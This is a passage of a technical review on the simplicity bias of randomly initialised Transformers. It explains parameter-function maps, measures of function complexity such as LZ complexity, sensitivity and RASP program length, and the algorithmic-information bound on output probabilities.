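# What Untrained Transformers Compute: Complexity Biases at Random Initialisation and Their Sources

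## What it means for an untrained Transformer to have a prior over functions

A Transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all large language models are Transformers. Like every neural network, it is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step, usually by gradient descent, which moves them in a direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. The weights need starting values, and the standard practice, called random initialisation, is to draw them at random from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero.

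A network with randomly drawn weights has learned nothing from data, but it already computes a function from inputs to outputs. Another draw can give a different function, and over many draws some functions turn up far more often than others. This matters because a large network can fit the same training examples with many different functions, most of which would do badly on new examples. Something must therefore favour the functions that do well. Researchers call this an inductive bias, and one candidate is the architecture itself, before any training.

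### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the central object. The parameter-function map sends each setting of the weights, $\theta$, to the function $f_\theta$ that the network then computes. Put a probability distribution on the weights and the map carries it over to functions:

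$$P(f) = \Pr_\theta\,[\,f_\theta = f\,].$$

The probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce it. These probabilities form the prior over functions, in the Bayesian sense of probabilities assigned before any data arrive.

$P(f)$ can be estimated directly by drawing weights many times and counting how often each function $f$ appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, using up to ten billion draws. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$, so counting identifies only the most probable ones. With longer inputs, even one function's table of outputs is too large to write down. Studies of Transformers therefore mostly report how some complexity score varies across draws, rather than $P(f)$ itself.

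The prior depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn as well as on the architecture, so a claim about which functions random Transformers favour is incomplete without that distribution. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compare this to coordinates in geometry, where uniform draws of $x$ and $y$ scatter points differently from uniform draws of an angle and a radius. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10, from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, and from two versions of Xavier initialisation, a common scheme that shrinks the weights as layers get wider. In a layer of 256 units, their Xavier normal scheme has a standard deviation of 1/16, which is 160 times smaller than that of the plain Gaussian.

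### Why many weight settings give one function

Many weight settings compute the same function, so functions need not have equal shares of weight space, as they would under a flat prior. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue this redundancy in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of $h$ neurons has $h!$ such arrangements. With the activation function ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,x)$, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also preserves the function. Attention layers have their own versions of both symmetries. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that exact rescalings are still possible in the components of current language models, including rotary position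 embeddings, grouped-query attention and gated MLP layers. Kim applied such rescalings to trained models, including one with 1.1 billion parameters, without changing their predictions.

These symmetries alone cannot explain an uneven prior, because reordering neurons gives a complicated function as many copies as a simple one, so long as the neurons differ from each other. The unevenness has to come from redundancy that only some functions have. A ReLU neuron that receives only negative values outputs zero, and its incoming weights can then vary without changing the function. Zhao and colleagues give the smallest case, in which $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$ is zero everywhere both at $a=0, b=0$ and at $a=0, b=-1$, but no swap or rescaling turns one setting into the other. A function that can be computed with much of the network inactive may therefore fill more of weight space. This is a reason to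 expect an uneven prior, but it is far from a proof that the prior favours simplicity.

### The smallest example

A threshold unit with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and no bias term (no constant added to the sum) is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The two weights are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

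On input 00 the sum is zero, so the output is always 0. On 10 the output depends only on the sign of $w_1$, and on 01 only on the sign of $w_2$. On 11 it depends on the sign of $w_1+w_2$, so when the signs differ the larger weight decides. That gives six cases:

| Weights | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Number of ones | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
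| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative and larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1 | 1/8 |
| $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ negative and larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 0 | $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 1 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ positive and larger in size, $w_2$ negative | 0, 0, 1, 1 | copy $x_1$ | 2 | 1/8 |
| $w_2$ positive and larger in size, $w_1$ negative | 0, 1, 0, 1 | copy $x_2$ | 2 | 1/8 |
| Both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 on every input except 00 | 3 | 1/4 |

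Two binary inputs allow sixteen functions, and ten of them never appear. Eight of these output 1 on input 00, where the unit always outputs 0. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive. AND would need two weights that are not positive but have a positive sum. These ten functions have probability zero because the unit cannot express them. Among the functions it can express, the prior gives some probability 1/4 and others 1/8.

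Summing the probabilities by the number of ones in the output table gives a uniform distribution, with probability 1/4 each for zero, one, two and three ones. A random pick among the eight output tables that start with 0 would give 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the unit doubles the probability of the table with no ones and the table with three. Weights of size 3 and 1 illustrate the reason, since their four equally likely sign combinations give three, two, one and zero ones. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves the same uniformity for any number of inputs.

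Only some of this depends on how one draws the weights. Doubling both weights changes no output, so their overall scale does not matter here, though it can with a bias term. But the four probabilities of 1/8 depend on the two weights coming from the same distribution. If $w_1$ were always larger in absolute value, "copy $x_1$" would have probability 1/4 and "copy $x_2$" would have probability 0, while the number of ones would still be uniform.

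### From prior to posterior

Suppose there is some training data $S$, a list of inputs with their correct outputs. Draw random weights, throw away every draw that gets an example wrong, and keep the rest. The functions that survive have probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \quad \text{if } f \text{ fits } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is the posterior. The data only cross functions out, and the odds among the survivors are the same as before.

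In the two-input example, if the only data point is that input 10 gives output 1, three functions remain possible. The one with three ones had prior probability 1/4, and "copy $x_1$" and "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" had 1/8 each, so their posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first two output 1 on the unseen input 11, so the probability of a 1 there rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With equal odds on all eight tables, it would have stayed at 1/2 however many other examples one had seen, so all of the generalisation in this example comes from the prior.

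Drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data is a useful baseline because it involves no optimiser, although nobody trains large models this way.

### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer reads tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, set out the standard design. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix:

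$$X^{(0)} = \mathrm{Embed}(i_1, \dots, i_T).$$

Attention then moves information between positions. From its input $X$ it computes queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and combines them:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query vector. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that sum to one, so each position receives a weighted average of the value vectors. Several of these "heads" run in parallel. With the usual small random weights, the scores are all close to zero and the shares are nearly equal, so attention at initialisation is close to a plain average, as Li and colleagues point out. It need not be when the weights have a standard deviation of 10.

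The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(X) = \phi(XW_{\text{up}})\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and without it the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. It can be ReLU, but GPT-2, the 2019 language model used in many of these experiments, has GELU instead. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, defined as $x$ times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Unlike tanh, both functions treat positive and negative inputs asymmetrically.

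Layer normalisation brings each position's vector to a standard size. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

The scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ are trainable, with $\gamma$ starting at one and $\beta$ at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

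A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output. With $F$ standing for either attention or the MLP, each step of the network is

$$X \leftarrow X + F(\mathrm{Norm}(X)).$$

After the last step, the output layer turns each vector into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}(X^{(L)})\,W_U.$$

A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

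### Classifier or generator

There are two ways to read a function off this machinery, and results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

Bhattamishra and colleagues treat the random Transformer as a classifier. The input is a string of bits plus one extra marker token, and the final vector at the marker determines whether the output is 0 or 1. Each draw of the weights gives one Boolean function, as in the two-input example. Most of their main results use 20-bit strings, so the function's table has about a million rows. For strings longer than ten bits, they estimate a function's complexity from 10,000 sampled inputs.

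Teney and colleagues drew fresh weights for an untrained GPT-2, gave it one random token, let it generate 100 more, and measured how compressible the result was, averaging over 1,000 sequences. The outcome depends on both the weights and the decoding rule, which chooses a token based on the next-token probabilities. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, even if it is only slightly more probable than the others. Under sampling, which draws the next token according to the probabilities, such a small difference would have little effect on the output.

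Greedy decoding itself also causes some repetition. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that it must end in a cycle. The model sees a limited window of tokens, only finitely many windows exist, and the same window always leads to the same next token, so once a window recurs, everything after it repeats. The proof covers any weights, trained or not. It does not explain repetition within 100 tokens, because the number of possible windows is enormous. According to work reviewed in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), trained models also tend to get stuck in loops, particularly under greedy decoding, and sampling methods are among the usual remedies.

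Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity...*, also used a newly initialised GPT-2 for each sequence. These sequences, of length 100, had a mean complexity of 98.00, against 98.36 for uniformly random ones. With 100,000 sequences per group, the difference is statistically beyond doubt but tiny, and it seems more consistent with sampling than with greedy decoding. Sequences from a trained GPT-2 of the same size averaged 60.81.

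### Architecture, optimiser and spectral bias

The prior over functions describes the architecture and its initialisation. Gradient descent can add other biases, because it follows a path through weight space and may not end at a typical point among those that fit the data. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained the same image classifier from many initialisation scales. With plain gradient descent on small batches of data, at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across the scales, although every version fitted the training data almost perfectly. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, the same architecture had a spread of 4.3 points, so the difference comes from the training.

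Spectral bias is a narrower idea that people often confuse with the prior. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. This result describes the order in which a network learns frequencies during training, so it doesn't directly describe an untrained network. It is still related to the prior, because when Rahaman and colleagues perturbed the trained weights in random directions, the high frequencies degraded most, which suggests that weights able to express them fill only a small part of weight space.

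ReLU shows why a network's prior over functions should be kept distinct from how fast it learns them. Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks compute simple functions at any depth or weight size they tried, unlike networks with other activation functions. Yet *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) lists ReLU among the activations that weaken spectral bias, since every neuron can put a kink in the function. Both can be right, because the first finding is about randomly drawn networks and the second is about learning speed.

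Comparing trained networks with random draws that happen to fit the data helps separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) makes this comparison in theory for matrix factorisation, a simplified model built from a product of matrices. Random draws generalise well when the product is deep relative to its width, but gradient descent is provably necessary when it is wide relative to its depth. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared the two on binary networks and found that the advantage of gradient learning generally shrinks as the training set grows. How much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from the optimiser therefore depends on the network's shape and the amount of training data.

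### Four views and three disputes

There are four current views of the Transformer's prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that random networks in general favour simple functions, for reasons that depend only weakly on the architecture. Teney and colleagues argue that each component raises or lowers complexity, and that the Transformer's prior reflects their combined effect. A third view focuses on attention, which averages over positions, so changing one input symbol seldom changes the output. Li and colleagues focus on the internal vectors, which come to point in nearly the same direction for different inputs. This may make the output repetitive.

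Researchers disagree about whether one can work out the prior of a whole Transformer from its parts, and about how far the prior before training predicts what the trained model does. They also disagree about whether a bias towards simple functions is an advantage, which it is only if the task is simple in the same sense.

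## How the complexity of a function or sequence is measured

Whether random networks favour simple functions depends on the measure of simplicity. Researchers use at least eight measures, which can rank even very small functions differently. Four functions of three bits show this. The constant function always outputs 0, and FIRST copies the first bit. MAJORITY outputs 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. PARITY outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd (some papers output 1 when it is even, which changes none of the scores below).

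### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. For a Boolean function, $x$ is the output table, ordered numerically by input. Switching to another computer changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$.

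Most strings are complex under this definition because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ can be shortened by more than ten bits.

No program can compute $K$ for every string, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop, and no general method can determine this. For small tables, the constant can also be larger than the differences one wants to measure.

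A function with low $K$ can still be hard for a neural network to learn. A few lines of code compute PARITY for inputs of any length, yet Transformers consistently fail to learn it, as Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*.

Prequential coding is one computable way to estimate a function's complexity, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. A learner predicts each label before training on it. The estimate is the total number of bits needed to correct these predictions, minus the number the final model would still need. It therefore depends on which functions the learner learns easily. If the learner is a neural network, the estimate is a partly circular way to test whether neural networks prefer simple functions.

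### LZ complexity

The usual stand-in for $K$ is based on a compression algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976, LZ76 for short. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is the longest stretch that already occurs earlier in the string, plus one new symbol. Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Typical Strings*, multiply the number of pieces $m$ by $\log_2 n$, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe one piece:

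$$C_{LZ}(x) = m \log_2 n.$$

The output table of FIRST is 00001111, which the algorithm cuts into 0, 0001 and 111. The first 0 is new. The next three 0s repeat it (a copy may overlap itself), and the 1 after them is new. The remaining 1s repeat that 1 until the string ends. With three pieces and $n=8$, the score is 9.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a variant that averages the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, and sets the score of a constant string to $\log_2 n$:

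$$K_{LZ}(x) = \begin{cases} \log_2 n & \text{if all symbols are equal} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n\,\big[m(x_1 \dots x_n) + m(x_n \dots x_1)\big] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives a score of 3 to the constant function, 9 to FIRST, 12 to MAJORITY and 15 to PARITY. A score of 15 bits makes no sense as a description length for an eight-bit string. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) notes that overestimates like this are common for short random strings, and rescales the scores to lie between 0 and $n$.

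Versions of the algorithm can also differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in a string. LZ78, from 1978, makes each piece the shortest one that differs from all earlier pieces. Erturk and colleagues flipped single bits in strings of length 200. In uniformly random strings, a flip changed either score by 3.0 on average, but in strings sampled evenly from every level of complexity, it changed the LZ76 score by 7.8 and the LZ78 score by 36. LZ78 scores of simple strings are therefore quite sensitive to single-bit changes.

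All these versions detect only repeated stretches. A short program can generate the digits of π, but the digits contain no repetition that the algorithm can use, so their LZ complexity is misleadingly high. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), predictions based on such scores should fail wherever many outputs are of this kind. Even a string with the highest possible LZ score need not be random, as the title of *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) indicates.

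Under LZ76, PARITY is the most complex of the four functions for three-bit inputs but very simple for 20-bit inputs. Its table has 5 pieces for three-bit inputs, 7 for four-bit inputs and 9 for five-bit inputs. At that rate, the table for 20-bit inputs, which has about a million entries, would have 39 pieces, while a random table of that size has roughly 50,000.

The order of the inputs can also affect the measured complexity. FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY each output four ones, so reordering the inputs can turn any of their tables into any other. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the effect is negligible if the order is simple, such as numerical order.

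### Fourier and Chebyshev complexity

For functions of continuous inputs, a natural measure is how quickly the output varies. Teney and colleagues evaluate a network with two inputs on a 64 × 64 grid and decompose the result into waves. Fourier complexity is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f) = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\lVert k \rVert}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|}.$$

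Here $k$ lists a wave's frequency along each input direction, $\lVert k \rVert$ is the overall frequency, and $\tilde f(k)$ is the wave's coefficient.

Because the score is an average, a function made of very low and very high frequencies can have the same score as one made only of medium frequencies. Teney and colleagues checked that the random networks they studied had a single peak in their spectrum, so this was not a problem there. The computation required is a harder limit, because the grid has $64^d$ points for $d$ inputs, which is more than $10^{18}$ for ten inputs.

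The polynomial version replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials, which begin $1$, $x$, $2x^2-1$, and takes the average order instead of the average frequency:

$$C_{\text{Chebyshev}}(f) = \frac{\sum_{n_1,n_2} |c_{n_1 n_2}|\,\lVert (n_1,n_2) \rVert}{\sum_{n_1,n_2} |c_{n_1 n_2}|}.$$

The coefficient $c_{n_1 n_2}$ belongs to the product of a polynomial of order $n_1$ in one input and one of order $n_2$ in the other. Like Fourier complexity, the polynomial measure reduces the whole spectrum to one average. The two measures differ on a straight ramp, which is a polynomial of order one. The discrete Fourier decomposition treats the grid as repeating, so the ramp has a jump at the edge, and representing it requires high frequencies.

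Teney and colleagues also compute LZ complexity on the same grid, after rounding the outputs to ten levels. Because the measures have no common unit, they rescale each one so that the observed values run from 0 to 1. A low score therefore means that a network is simple compared with the others in the experiment.

### Entropy and sensitivity

Boolean functions allow more exact measures. The crudest is the entropy of the output table. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs give output 1, the entropy is

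$$H(f) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 0 for a constant function and 1 when half the outputs are ones. A low-entropy function is simple in one sense, because one can describe it by listing its few exceptional inputs. Mingard and colleagues prove that a non-constant function of $n$ bits with $t$ ones among its outputs has a formula with fewer than $2n\min(t, 2^n-t)$ logical connectives. But a simple function need not have low entropy. FIRST has maximum entropy, and its formula, $x_1$, has no connectives.

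Sensitivity depends on which inputs give which outputs. The sensitivity of $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. The average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs:

$$s(f,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})], \qquad \mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(f,x).$$

The string $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing the average by $n$ gives the normalised average sensitivity, which is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

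Two functions with the same average sensitivity can distribute it very differently across inputs. Kövér and colleagues therefore use the sensitivity profile $(K_0, K_1, \dots, K_n)$, where $K_j$ is the number of inputs with sensitivity exactly $j$ and is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. The profile doesn't record which inputs are sensitive or which of their bits matter, so different functions can have the same profile.

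### The link to Fourier degree

Boolean functions have a Fourier expansion of their own, which *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses to study simplicity in Transformers. Write each bit and each output as $+1$ instead of 0 and $-1$ instead of 1. Every function is then a sum of products of input bits:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The sum runs over all subsets $S$ of the input positions. The degree of $f$ is the size of the largest subset with a non-zero coefficient.

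Average sensitivity follows directly from these coefficients. Flipping bit $i$ reverses the sign of every product that contains $x_i$ and leaves the rest alone, so

$$\frac{f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i})}{2} = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat f_S \prod_{j \in S} x_j.$$

The left side is $\pm 1$ if the flip changes the output and 0 if it does not. Its square, averaged over all inputs, is therefore the probability that flipping bit $i$ matters. On the right side, products over different subsets average to zero when multiplied together, so only the squared coefficients remain. Summing over $i$ counts each subset once for every bit it contains:

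$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \sum_{S} |S|\,\hat f_S^{\,2}.$$

The squared coefficients of a $\pm 1$ function add up to 1, so average sensitivity is an average of subset sizes weighted by the squared coefficients. For example, MAJORITY on three bits is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$. Each squared coefficient is 1/4, so the three subsets of size 1 and the one subset of size 3 give an average sensitivity of $3 \times \tfrac14 + 3 \times \tfrac14 = 1.5$.

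| | Constant | FIRST | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for 000, 001, ..., 111 | 00000000 | 00001111 | 00010111 | 01101001 |
| LZ76 pieces, read forwards | 0, 0000000 | 0, 0001, 111 | 0, 001, 011, 1 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 1 |
| Number of pieces | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Inputs with sensitivity zero | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sensitivity profile | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 8) |
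| Fourier degree | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

FIRST is simpler than MAJORITY by average sensitivity, but more complex by the number of inputs with zero sensitivity. Every three-bit input to FIRST has one bit whose flip changes the output, while MAJORITY has two inputs, 000 and 111, where no single flip does. The reversal persists for longer inputs. At 21 bits, FIRST still has an average sensitivity of 1 and no zero-sensitivity inputs, while MAJORITY has an average of about 3.7 even though about two thirds of its inputs have zero sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues use this count to argue that Transformers cannot learn FIRST on very long inputs, despite its low average sensitivity.

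Degree can be misleading because it ignores how small a nonzero coefficient is. The AND of 20 bits has degree 20, the highest possible, although it outputs 0 on all but one of about a million inputs. Its average sensitivity is about 0.00004. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that sensitivity is polynomially related to degree and to the depth of decision trees, but this holds for the maximum sensitivity over all inputs, which is 20 for this function, and not for the average.

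Average sensitivity is also hard to apply outside Boolean functions. Sentences vary in length and use a large vocabulary, so there is no single way to "flip" a word. For sentiment classifiers, Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced each word ten times with a random one and counted how often the predicted label changed. This score depends on which replacement words are available. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* adds that average sensitivity does not extend easily to real-valued outputs, and that in language models every token has at least some influence.

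### What counts as low

Researchers usually compare random networks with functions drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Each output of such a function is an independent fair coin toss, so two neighbouring inputs have different outputs with probability 1/2, and the normalised average sensitivity is close to 1/2. Its standard deviation across draws is about 0.024 for 7-bit inputs and 0.00015 for 20-bit inputs. Constant functions, at 0, and PARITY, at 1, are equally far from this baseline.

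A random function has one zero-sensitivity input on average, regardless of input length. An input of $N$ bits has sensitivity zero if all $N$ of its neighbours share its output, which happens with probability $2^{-N}$, and there are $2^N$ inputs. Kövér and colleagues show that the number of such inputs approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as $N$ grows, so about 63% of random functions have at least one.

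Uniformly random sequences are almost incompressible. Erturk and colleagues found that the distribution of LZ76 scores for random binary strings peaks near the length of the string, and that only two strings of each length, all zeros and all ones, have the lowest score. A large vocabulary leaves even less to compress because tokens repeat less often. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a uniformly random sequence of 100 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no repeated token.

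Almost any regularity makes a function or sequence simpler than a uniformly random one, so being simpler than these random baselines is weak evidence of a strong simplicity bias. Comparing two architectures on the same measure is more informative.

### Program length in RASP

RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a Transformer. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) explain it in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. A program is a fixed list of steps with no loops or branches. Some steps apply the same operation at every position, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions by comparing keys with queries and average the values found there, as attention does. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that solves it for inputs of every length:

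$$C_{\text{RASP}}(f) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ is a RASP program and } p(x) = f(x) \text{ for all } x\,\}.$$

The formula resembles Kolmogorov complexity, but restricting the language can change how functions rank by complexity. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) reports that PARITY has no short program in RASP-L, the version of RASP that Zhou and colleagues use, although it takes only a few lines of ordinary code.

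In another version, C-RASP, positions can share information only by counting how many earlier positions meet a condition. MAJORITY then takes a single comparison between the number of ones and the number of zeros. Without positional information, FIRST takes two rounds of counting, one to find the position with nothing before it and another to carry that position's bit to the end of the string. One round is enough if the program has positional information. The number of nested rounds is called the program's depth. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) reports a theorem that a C-RASP program of depth $k$ exists for a task exactly when some fixed-precision Transformer with $k$ layers can do it.

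Most of the evidence for this measure comes from trained models and may not apply to random ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found that the existence of a C-RASP program predicted which tasks Transformers could extend to longer inputs, and did so better than standard measures of circuit or language complexity. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted simple RASP programs from small Transformers that had learned such tasks. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* suggests that large random Transformers would mix many computations chaotically, so a short program need not be easy to find by training.

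The measure also has practical problems. People usually write the programs by hand, so the length they find is only an upper bound on the minimum. The result can also depend heavily on which version of RASP is used. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) proves that C-RASP needs exponentially large programs for a retrieval task that ordinary Transformers solve efficiently. The task requires attention that depends on the content of the tokens, and C-RASP has no such attention.

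### How far the measures agree

Several of these measures agree fairly well in random networks. Teney and colleagues found that Fourier, polynomial and LZ complexity correlate closely across random MLPs, networks made only of layers like a Transformer's MLP layers. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 100 million sets of weights for a small Boolean network and found that LZ complexity correlated with entropy, the size of the smallest Boolean expression, and the fraction of inputs with non-zero sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that average sensitivity correlated with entropy, expression size and this same fraction in random Transformers on 7-bit inputs.

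These measures agree partly because they all rate a function as simple if it gives the same output on almost all inputs. When few inputs give output 1, few bit flips can change the output, so sensitivity is low. If the fraction of such inputs is $p$, normalised average sensitivity is at most $2\min(p, 1-p)$. A function with few 1s also has low entropy, a short formula and long runs of zeros that the LZ algorithm can compress. All these measures will therefore correlate across a collection of networks that includes many lopsided functions, even if they disagree about balanced functions such as FIRST and PARITY.

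Correlations between measures also depend on which objects one samples. Almost all uniformly random strings are complex under every measure, so a uniform sample hides disagreements about simple strings. To avoid this, Erturk and colleagues sampled strings of length 200 evenly from each level of complexity. LZ76 agreed closely with a method that predicts each bit from the bits before it. But LZ78 and the block decomposition method, which scores short blocks using small Turing machines, each rated as simple some strings that the other rated as complex.

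Long token sequences add a further difficulty. Unlike a function's output table, a generated sequence contains the outputs for only one chain of contexts, and the function may behave quite differently on others. A complicated function can fall into a short loop and produce a very compressible sequence. The rule "add one to the last token's index" is simple, but it produces 100 different tokens and so gets the highest LZ score.

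Token indices are arbitrary labels, so a Fourier decomposition over them would mean little, and the bit-flip definition of sensitivity does not apply directly. Teney and colleagues report only LZ complexity for their GPT-2 sequences. Their correlations between complexity measures come from MLPs evaluated on a grid, so we cannot use them to confirm that a compressible GPT-2 sequence comes from a simple function.

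## View one: random networks in general favour simple functions

On the first view, a random Transformer's bias towards simple functions is one case of a much wider pattern. In many systems, a simple fixed rule maps a very large number of possible inputs to a smaller number of possible outputs. Random inputs to these systems are often far more likely to produce simple outputs than complicated ones. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave a general argument for this pattern in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, and *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists examples that include the shapes of RNA molecules and proteins, models of financial markets, and systems of differential equations. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the argument to neural networks, with the weights as the input and the function as the output. If they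 are right, one can predict roughly which functions a random Transformer favours without studying attention or layer normalisation.

### The bound from algorithmic information theory

The argument starts from a general-purpose computer that runs random programs. If a fair coin decides each bit, a particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so outputs with a short program turn up often. By the coding theorem, the probability of an output $x$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity.

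A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and nobody can compute $K$. Dingle and colleagues therefore derived a weaker statement, which covers ordinary maps and uses a computable stand-in $\tilde K$, such as LZ complexity:

$$P(x) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(x)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map and on the complexity measure, but not on the output. If $a=1$, ten extra bits of complexity reduce the upper bound on an output's probability by a factor of about a thousand.

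The reasoning behind the version with true Kolmogorov complexity is short. Take a map $g$ whose inputs are $n$ bits long. A program can run $g$ on every possible input, count how often each output occurs, and assign shorter codewords to the more frequent outputs. An output with probability $P(x)$ gets a codeword of about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits. This codeword, together with a description of $g$ and the number $n$, is enough to reconstruct $x$, so

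$$K(x) \le -\log_2 P(x) + K(g) + K(n) + \text{constant}.$$

If $g$ has a short description, a complex output cannot be probable, because its high probability would itself provide a short description.

Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for applying the bound and argue that neural networks meet them:

| Condition | Why neural networks should meet it |
|---|---|
| The map is much simpler than a typical output | The map reads the weights, fills in the network and evaluates it on every input. Its description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits $n$, while a typical Boolean function takes $2^n$ bits to describe |
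| There are many more inputs than outputs | Networks usually have far more weight settings than functions |
| There are many outputs | Networks can express a huge number of functions |
| The map is non-linear | Activation functions make it non-linear |
| The outputs are not mostly pseudorandom, like the digits of π | In their experiments, no function had both high probability and high LZ complexity |

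Nothing in the table depends on the type of network. The code for a Transformer is also short compared with the output table of a typical function on long inputs, which is the main reason to treat Transformers as one more instance.

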